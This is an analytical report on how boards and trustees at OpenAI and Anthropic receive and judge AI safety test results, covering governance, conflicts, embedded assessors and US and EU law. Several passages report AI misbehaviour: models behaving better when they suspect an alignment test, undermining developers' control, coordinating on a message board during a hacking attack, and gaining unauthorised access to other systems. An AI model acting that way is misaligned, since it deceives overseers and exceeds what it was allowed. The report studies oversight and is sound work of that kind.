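Two of the five people on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could probably find the flaws in a technical test report without help. None of Anthropic's four trustees has made a career of testing AI models, though one is an astrophysicist who has spent decades judging difficult measurements. The trustees are more financially independent because they own no shares in Anthropic. No public evidence suggests that either group has its own technical staff, so both depend mostly on what company employees and a few outside testers tell them.

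### Who could read a test report?

The table counts people as specialists if their own work has included testing AI models, attacking their safeguards, or studying whether they behave as intended. It assumes that none of the committee's four earlier members has left.

| Member | Body | Field | Specialist in AI testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | OpenAI's committee | Machine learning, including ways to break models' safeguards | Yes |
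| Paul Christiano | OpenAI's committee | AI alignment | Yes |
| Adam D'Angelo | OpenAI's committee | Software; runs Quora | No, but has a technical background |
| Paul Nakasone | OpenAI's committee | Cyber operations; led the National Security Agency | No, but knows cyber threats well |
| Nicole Seligman | OpenAI's committee | Law | No |
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Anthropic's Trust | Global health | No |
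| Richard Fontaine | Anthropic's Trust | National security policy | No |
| Ben Bernanke | Anthropic's Trust | Economics | No |
| Christopher Stubbs | Anthropic's Trust | Astrophysics | No, but knows how measurements go wrong |

Christiano was one of Anthropic's first trustees. He left in 2024 and joined the OpenAI nonprofit's board in September 2026. The Trust now lacks a specialist like him, but it still had an empty seat in late October, which the trustees could give to someone who tests models for a living.

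Stubbs comes closest at present. Kahn reported that he belongs to JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology. Members of such a group have to judge technical claims outside their own fields, much as a trustee does. Stubbs has also written about how to keep AI-assisted research reproducible when a model can give different answers to the same question. Safety tests have the same problem, because a model may accept a dangerous request that it refused before.

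Both groups lack some relevant expertise. Nobody on OpenAI's committee is a biologist, although biological weapons are among the main dangers the company tests for. None of Anthropic's trustees is a biologist either, but Vas Narasimhan, who sits on the board's safety and risk committee, is a physician who runs a drug company. Anthropic's board also includes an expert on AI models, Dario Amodei, but as chief executive he makes the launch decisions that the other directors would review.

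### The case for generalists

Whoever decides on a launch has to understand the test scores, but also weigh a small chance of disaster against everyday benefits, judge how far to trust the people presenting the evidence, and if necessary stand up to a popular chief executive. Bernanke led the US central bank through the 2008 financial crisis, and Nakasone commanded people who attack and defend computer networks. A researcher who has only run tests may be worse at this than either of them, and may share assumptions with the testers that an outsider would question.

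Specialists also come from a small field with many ties to the companies. Christiano, for example, used to work at OpenAI. A committee made up only of AI researchers could easily consist of former colleagues of the company's managers.

Generalists may not know which follow-up questions to ask. In the invented example from the first section, a model's safeguards failed in three attempts out of ten. If managers then told the directors that engineers had fixed the weakness and that the model now blocked all ten attempts, a generalist might well be satisfied. A specialist would ask whether the red team had tried new wordings or only repeated the old ones, because engineers can block the old wordings without fixing the underlying fault. A specialist would also notice that ten attempts are too few to show that the weakness is gone, since safeguards that still failed one time in ten would block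 all ten attempts by luck about 35% of the time.

Generalists can learn to ask such questions, but they would struggle to tell a good answer from a merely confident one. At OpenAI, the other three members can turn to Kolter and Christiano, but if they always defer, only two members are in effect judging the results. Anthropic's trustees include no such specialists, and the outside reviews they can request may come too late to affect a launch. OpenAI's mix of specialists and generalists seems better suited to reading test results.

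### Time and staff

Even a specialist needs time. D'Angelo runs a company and Kolter leads a university department, while Shah and Fontaine each run a large organisation.

One current project gives an idea of how much work a thorough check takes. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models pursue hidden aims, plans to have six people work inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine the methods OpenAI uses to align and control them. That is 24 person-months, or about 500 working days. If the committee's five members each spent two days a month on committee work, which is only a guess, they would have 120 days a year between them to cover all models and incidents.

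Staff could make up some of the difference, but the OpenAI nonprofit seems to have hired few people for this. It hired its first full-time staff in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, according to the coalition Not For Private Gain. The coalition could find only hires for grantmaking and general operations, not for overseeing the company. In September the nonprofit still had no chief executive. The coalition rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with its promise to give the nonprofit the people and resources it needs, and asked the company to publish figures for the committee's funding, personnel and access to OpenAI's technology.

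The committee can borrow the company's employees, so it may have help that outsiders can't see. But borrowed engineers would go back to working for the managers whose tests they had criticised. Even two or three analysts who answered only to Kolter could read the full staff reports before each launch and tell the directors what the managers' briefing had left out.

The only help the trustees are known to get is from company briefings and outside reviewers. They may need good analysis even more than OpenAI's committee does, because they have less power to act on a finding themselves and would have to persuade someone else to act.

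### Who could lose money from a delay?

Anthropic's trustees own no shares in the company, so they don't directly lose money if a launch is delayed. Some board members do own shares, and two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are among the company's largest shareholders. Trustees can still have other reasons to please managers, such as the prospect of a job at Anthropic. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the Trust and took a job there.

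At OpenAI, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, including three of the committee's five members, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. The restructuring agreements forbid them to consider shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions, but they are unlikely to forget what they hear about sales and investors at company board meetings.

Directors who serve on both boards must have yearly training on their separate duties. Outside lawyers and the company's chief compliance officer give this training, so a company employee helps teach directors when to put the nonprofit first. Not For Private Gain also asked whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyer. A director who wanted to stop a launch over managers' objections would have good reason to want one.

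The nonprofit has a financial interest too, because it owns a stake in the company. Not For Private Gain valued that stake at close to $200 billion. If news of a serious delay cut the company's value by 1%, the nonprofit would lose about $2 billion on paper. In March it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Even Kolter and Christiano, who serve only the nonprofit, might therefore feel that a delay would take money from medical research or other good causes.

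Some directors also have business ties. The *OpenAI Report Card* says D'Angelo owns shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring agreements. He would benefit if OpenAI kept growing and needed more chips, though delaying one model by a few weeks would probably make little difference to him. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also own shares in Cerebras.

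David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. Neither is known to be on the safety committee, so their ties matter mainly if the committee needs the full board's agreement to delay a launch. Not For Private Gain said most of the directors had business ties that could affect their judgment.

Kolter has a tie too, to Gray Swan, an AI safety and security start-up he co-founded. OpenAI listed him as Gray Swan's chief technical adviser when it announced his appointment in 2024. Large AI developers are natural customers for such a business. If OpenAI used Gray Swan's tests as evidence for a launch, Kolter would be judging the work of a company he co-founded, and the other members would need to know that. None of these ties shows that anyone has let money affect a safety decision.

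### Can findings bypass management?

In November 2026 OpenAI created a new way for test findings to reach the committee. It announced that four outside organisations would work inside the company as "embedded assessors", using some of the same models, records and tools as its researchers. Altman had promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic made a similar pledge.

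Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) is the clearest published description of the committee's part in this. Under the pilot's terms, disagreements about access or redactions go first to a contact at OpenAI and then to executives and the committee. If that doesn't settle them, Transluce can go directly to the committee. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings.

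This matters most for models OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will study at least one such model but can't publish results about it, so the directors should learn things the public won't. If the assessors had found something like the agents' message board before the Hugging Face attack, the committee could have read about it even if no executive had thought it worth mentioning.

However, OpenAI still controls much of what the assessors can find out. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for the staff it sends, and OpenAI can refuse requests for more access. The committee might therefore get an uncensored report that misses problems because the assessors were denied access. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI approved or declined, so the directors could at least see what was refused and press managers to allow it. Transluce is not taking payment for the work, though OpenAI is covering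 the computing costs.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
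| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December; unredacted findings go to the committee |

The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) include one for oversight and settling disputes, so the other three organizations may have a similar route to the committee. But they are not all equally independent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work. He also cited a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

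Many safety researchers complained that the access was much narrower than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards existed yet for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

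By early December Apollo was in a public dispute with OpenAI. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training." OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). If Apollo's terms are like Transluce's, Apollo could ask the committee to settle the matter. The directors' answer would help indicate whether they want to see more than managers choose to show them.

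The new arrangement is still an improvement for the committee. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve what it published, so directors who relied on the published report would have read a text that management had approved. Sending the committee a complete copy solves this problem, provided that a member has time to read it.

Employees could also warn directors themselves. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, any employee can report a possible violation through the company's procedure for raising concerns, but the framework does not guarantee that the report will reach the committee. At Anthropic, such reports reach the board, though not necessarily the trustees. These channels are for reporting possible violations, so an engineer who only thinks that a test result looks worse than managers believe has to find a director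 willing to listen.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Employees are also less likely to speak up if they think they could be fired for it. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published their letter to the committee on 8 October, and in it they denied mishandling sensitive information.

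The next day, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not say what information was involved (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI models' behaviour can still be monitored. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety above its near-term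 corporate interests.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company testing dangerous models has good reason to protect its secrets, and safety researchers can break confidentiality rules like anyone else. But OpenAI had asked METR to investigate, so OpenAI employees had to tell METR things that were not public. If the limits on what they could share were unclear, a researcher could have broken them while trying to help.

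The committee is better placed to find out, since it could demand the investigation's findings and compare them with the researchers' account. Christiano knows this kind of work well, but METR began as a team at a research organisation he founded, so he might have to leave METR's part in the dispute to other members.

Even if the dismissals were justified, they could reduce how much the committee hears. The three researchers said former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal at OpenAI. Employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to tell outsiders as little as possible.

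The rules for the embedded assessors could add to this caution. OpenAI has approved certain employees to speak to Apollo. Anyone else who approaches Apollo's assessors can't have a substantive conversation with them until OpenAI is involved, according to NPR. An employee worried about a manager therefore can't raise it with them discreetly. OpenAI says the assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

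### When an accurate report misleads

Directors could receive every test result on time, from honest testers, and still misjudge a model. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, its results may not show how it will behave for customers.

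An invented briefing shows how much this could matter. Managers accurately report that a model behaved well in all 100 of its alignment tests. If the tests were like real use, the directors could be 95% confident that the model would misbehave in fewer than about 3% of similar situations. But suppose the model suspected a test in 96 of the cases and behaved well in those only for that reason. Then only the other four results would be evidence about real use, and the directors could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 53%.

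This is close to the worst case, because a model may notice a test and still behave as it would have anyway. The institute's 96% measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test, not how often this changed its behaviour. But a model might also recognise a test without mentioning it, and the remaining four cases would then be no more reliable than the rest.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists models' awareness of being tested among the main weaknesses of tests done shortly before release. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that this awareness affects how models behave. Assessors who can study a model during training and internal use are more likely to see what it does when it doesn't suspect a test. This is one reason the limits on Apollo's access matter to the committee.

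Kolter and Christiano would probably know to ask how often a model suspected it was being tested and whether it behaved differently when it did. They might also ask for results from real internal use, or from experiments in which researchers made the model less suspicious. Bernanke or Seligman could ask the same questions, but only if someone had told them that models can recognise tests. Managers could always report how often the model suspected a test next to its score. A director would not need to be a specialist to see the problem with "no failures in 100 tests; the model suspected a test in 96".

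## Do the law or other developers' rules put test results before a board?

California, New York and the European Union all have rules for developers of the most capable AI models, but none requires managers to show a board a model's test results before launch. Delaware's corporate law comes closest, because it requires directors to set up some way of hearing about their company's most serious risks, though it leaves the details to them. The published rules at Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI appear to leave launch decisions to managers. OpenAI and Anthropic are unusual in giving people outside management written rights over safety findings, although executives at both companies still make the ordinary launch decisions.

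### Delaware's oversight duty

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so Delaware's courts decide what their directors owe them. The duty to oversee a company's risks comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company. It had paid about $250 million in fines and repayments over illegal payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure that important information reaches them. He also thought that a claim that directors had failed in this duty might be the hardest in corporate law for a shareholder to win.

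In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court said directors breach the duty either by making no effort to create a reporting system or by knowingly ignoring the one they have. Shareholders must show bad faith, so a mediocre system or an honest mistake doesn't make directors liable. But a director who acts in bad faith may have to pay damages personally, and the company's charter can't waive that liability.

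Shareholders nearly always lost such cases until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which concerned Blue Bell, a company that made only ice cream. Its products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety and no schedule for discussing it. Managers had received alarming reports about contamination, but the board's minutes showed only favourable news. Blue Bell replied that it followed food safety regulations and that managers regularly discussed operations with the board. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case continue because directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor "mission critical" risks, which for an ice cream maker plainly include food safety.

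In 2021 a Delaware judge applied this reasoning to a far more complicated product, Boeing's 737 MAX. Two of the airliners had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that managers raised the subject only when they chose to, and that employees' safety complaints had no route to the directors. They also alleged that after the first crash the board accepted managers' assurances that the aircraft was safe. The judge allowed the claims to proceed, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

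Neither case reached trial. In both, the court assumed the shareholders' allegations were true, as courts do at that stage. The cases show what a court may find unacceptable, but not how much reporting is enough.

A case about a drug company, Clovis Oncology, is closer to the problem of test results. Clovis had one promising cancer drug and reported better results for it than its own trial rules allowed. Shareholders alleged that the directors had seen reports revealing this and done nothing, and in 2019 the judge let that claim proceed too. Directors who receive a bad test result are therefore in some ways more exposed to such claims than directors who never see it, but they can't protect themselves by arranging not to be told.

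### An invented company with a dangerous result

Suppose a Delaware company sells only an AI model. Three weeks before a launch, its testers find that the new version can shut down a simulated power grid in six out of ten attempts. The company launches it, criminals use it to black out a city, and the company loses billions of dollars in lawsuits and sales. Its shareholders then sue the directors.

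| What happened before the launch | Likely strength of the shareholders' case |
|---|---|
| The board had no safety committee and no regular safety reports, and managers never mentioned the result | Strong, since the facts resemble Blue Bell's |
| The board received regular reports, but the head of testing hid this result | Weak against the directors, stronger against the head of testing if that person was an officer |
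| The directors read the result and approved the launch without asking about it | Fairly strong, if shareholders can show that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty |
| The directors questioned the testers, required a new safeguard and then approved the launch | Weak, because courts rarely second-guess a decision made in good faith |

The second row reflects a 2023 ruling about McDonald's, in which a Delaware judge held that officers have their own oversight duty. An officer who learns of a serious danger in their area has to deal with it or report it upward.

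None of this would necessarily have stopped the launch. The duty sets no deadline for telling the board, so a quarterly safety report could satisfy it even if the model went on sale between two reports. The shareholders could recover money only because the company lost some, so they would have had little to claim if the model had harmed strangers without costing the company anything.

The shareholders would also have an easier case if the company had broken a law. Delaware judges are reluctant to hold directors liable for misjudging an ordinary business risk. In 2022 a judge dismissed a suit over the hacking of SolarWinds, a software company. The committee responsible for cybersecurity had allegedly not reported to the full board in the two years before the attack was discovered, but the directors had not broken any law or ignored clear warnings. Until recently, AI developers could have made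 a similar argument about dangerous models, because few laws dealt with such models. The new safety laws weaken that argument, since a board that lets managers break them is tolerating illegal conduct.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have board committees for safety, so a claim that their directors made no effort to oversee it would probably fail. A claim that directors ignored a warning would be more plausible, especially at OpenAI. If OpenAI's agents caused serious damage again, a court might treat the Hugging Face attack as a warning, much as the judge treated Boeing's first crash. Anthropic's trustees are not directors, so these cases don't apply to them directly.

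Delaware law could also help outsiders find out what directors saw. Shareholders with credible grounds to suspect wrongdoing can inspect board minutes and the papers that directors received, and such records helped shareholders of Blue Bell and Boeing write their complaints. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, almost anyone could buy one and ask for these records on those grounds. The records of OpenAI's committee are harder to get this way because the committee belongs to a nonprofit, which has no shareholders.

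### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or have begun to. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), such a company must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must describe how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also describe its "internal governance practices", but it can choose what those are, so it could comply by giving every decision to one executive.

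The legislature did require employees' anonymous reports of danger to reach directors. Large developers must let employees who work on the risk of serious incidents make these reports, and must share the reports and the company's responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. A director accused of wrongdoing does not receive the report about it. An engineer who thinks managers are underrating a test result can use this process to reach the board. The engineer needs only to believe in good faith that the result points to a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and doesn't have to show that anyone broke a rule.

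This route may be too slow to affect a launch. On a strict reading of the law, a company that passed on its first-quarter reports on 1 January could hold a report made on 2 January until 30 June. At OpenAI, the reports would presumably go to the directors of the company that develops the models rather than to the nonprofit's committee, though the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, should see them under the restructuring agreements. At Anthropic, they go to the board, and the law gives the trustees no right to them.

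The same law forbids retaliation against these employees, but only for disclosures to certain people, including the attorney general, federal authorities and their own superiors. Outside evaluators such as METR are not on the list. This provision might therefore do little for the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October if the dispute is only about what they told METR, though other California laws may protect them.

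State officials have firmer rights to information than directors do. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. The law doesn't require managers to give either document to their own board.

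A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. Bad publicity and the risk of a shareholder suit would probably worry directors more than the penalty.

Still, the penalty can turn a voluntary promise to a board into a legal duty. In its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote partly for this law, OpenAI promises to show the safety committee material changes to the framework. Managers who failed to do so would break California law. If OpenAI also promised to send the committee every major test report a week before launch, that promise would become enforceable too, so the law gives companies a reason to promise their boards as little as possible.

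Not For Private Gain noted that some critics believed OpenAI had broken California's AI safety laws by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model.

A larger gap is that SB 53 did not apply to the Hugging Face attack, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Most of the law's definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception greatly increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI had opposed the law but in August asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

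California is still working out how to apply the law. One open question, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), is how detailed companies' frameworks should be. If the state requires enough detail, companies could have to specify which results their directors see. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the former trustee who now works for Anthropic, co-wrote the report.

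### New York and Illinois

New York's law resembles California's but does even less to inform boards. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to describe their internal governance "in detail", a phrase missing from California's version. But the act does not mention directors and has no counterpart to California's quarterly employee reports.

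Developers will have 72 hours, instead of 15 days, to report incidents to the state. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further reporting rules. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Legislators originally set these figures at $10 million and $30 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

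Illinois's law may do more to show whether boards get what companies have promised them. On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law and the first to require yearly independent audits, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The audits begin in 2028 and must cover a developer's internal controls and governance. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that the developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days. If a company's framework promised to brief its directors, an auditor could check whether it had done so.

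### The European code

The EU's Code of Practice deals with boards much more directly. It is voluntary, but it offers companies a recognised way to comply with the AI Act, whose rules for the most capable models are binding. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that sign the code get less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance another way. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

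In that chapter, the European Commission (2025) divides responsibility for "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, into four jobs:

- A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company manages the risks.
- The executives in charge of research and products manage the risks that their work creates.
- At least one other executive, who does not run research or products, monitors how they do it.
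- Someone like a head of internal audit tells the board or independent body whether the whole system is adequate.

A company does not have to divide the jobs in this exact way, but the Commission presumes that a company that does has met the requirement. OpenAI's committee and the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board both seem to fit the first job. The third job could be harder for OpenAI to fill, because it put its safety work back under research in July 2026. Unless another executive independent of research monitors the risks, OpenAI would have to justify its arrangement some other way.

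The fourth job is the closest the code comes to requiring a report to the board. But it concerns whether the company's methods are sound, not what a particular model did in a test, and the code sets no date for it. A board could be told that the testing process was adequate and then hear nothing about the next model the company launches.

A company must give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted report on each model's risks and safeguards by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if it supplies an interim report. As in California, outside officials have a clearer right to a model's results than the company's own directors do. The code does require boards to make sure that the people responsible for these risks have enough staff, money, computing power and information. That requirement could help OpenAI's committee if, as critics suspect, it has no staff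 of its own.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's annual turnover were four times its third-quarter revenue, 3% would be about $2 billion. But the fines are for breaking the AI Act, so a company that departs from the code can still try to show that it complied with the act.

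### Who decides at other developers?

At Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, a management group called the Launch Review forum approves model releases (Google, 2026). A separate AGI Futures Council includes senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Some directors may discuss dangerous results there with the people responsible for them, which is more contact than many boards have. But Google describes the council as complementing the launch reviews, and has not said that the council can stop a release.

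Google DeepMind also requires a safety case, a written argument that a model's risks are acceptable, for models that reach certain danger levels. It has applied this requirement to large internal rollouts as well as releases since September 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April, adds a section on governance. A critical review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called that section thin and objected that the company still relied on its own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

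Meta's first framework, from February 2025, gave the decision to a leadership team, which could approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. In April 2026, Meta announced what it called a more rigorous version in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). According to Not For Private Gain, Meta's models, like Anthropic's, have gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after being accidentally left in an unsandboxed environment. Meta's directors have also faced a suit over users' privacy under the Caremark rule, which they settled in July 2025 after one day of trial.

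Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), unrelated to OpenAI's document of the same name, is clearer about who decides. Staff send the test results and a recommendation to the executives in charge of AI governance, who make the final decision or delegate it. Microsoft says the process is subject to internal audit and board oversight, but it does not commit to showing its directors any particular test results.

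xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, planned in its 2025 *Risk Management Framework* to make a named employee responsible for each major kind of risk. It did not describe any decision by a board. Musk runs the company, so he presumably has the last word.

| Developer | Who receives the findings | Who decides on an ordinary launch | Published role of directors or trustees |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, then the chief executive | Chief executive or a designee | A nonprofit board committee can halt a release |
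| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, then the board and Trust | The same two executives | Both bodies must approve some Risk Reports |
| Google DeepMind | Launch Review forum | Launch Review forum | Some Alphabet directors sit on an advisory council |
| Meta (2025 framework) | Reviewers, then a leadership team | The leadership team | No specific role in launches |
| Microsoft (2025 framework) | Executives in charge of AI governance | The same executives or their delegates | General oversight |
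| xAI (2025 framework) | Employees responsible for each risk | Presumably the chief executive | None described |

Of the six companies, only OpenAI is known to have given a committee of directors explicit power to halt a release. Anthropic is the only one that has promised in a published policy to send its risk documents to its board, and the only one with a separate trust that must approve some of them. In practice the companies differ less, because managers at all six receive the results first and make most of the decisions.

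Directors at other developers could also stop a launch by majority vote, whether or not their company has a written rule about it. But Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Google's two founders control most of the votes at Alphabet, so directors who blocked a model against the founders' wishes could lose their seats. OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's Trust make it hard for investors to remove some directors.

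OpenAI and Anthropic also have more reason to involve their boards than Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft do, because those three have large businesses apart from AI models. A dangerous model could ruin a company that sells little else. OpenAI and Anthropic resemble Blue Bell in this respect, so a Delaware court would probably expect their directors to follow safety closely.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's unusual arrangements depend mostly on documents the companies wrote themselves. OpenAI must warn California's attorney general before materially changing its safety committee's authority. Anthropic's board need only consult its trustees before voting to stop sending them Risk Reports, and neither SB 53 nor the European code would require it to reverse that decision.
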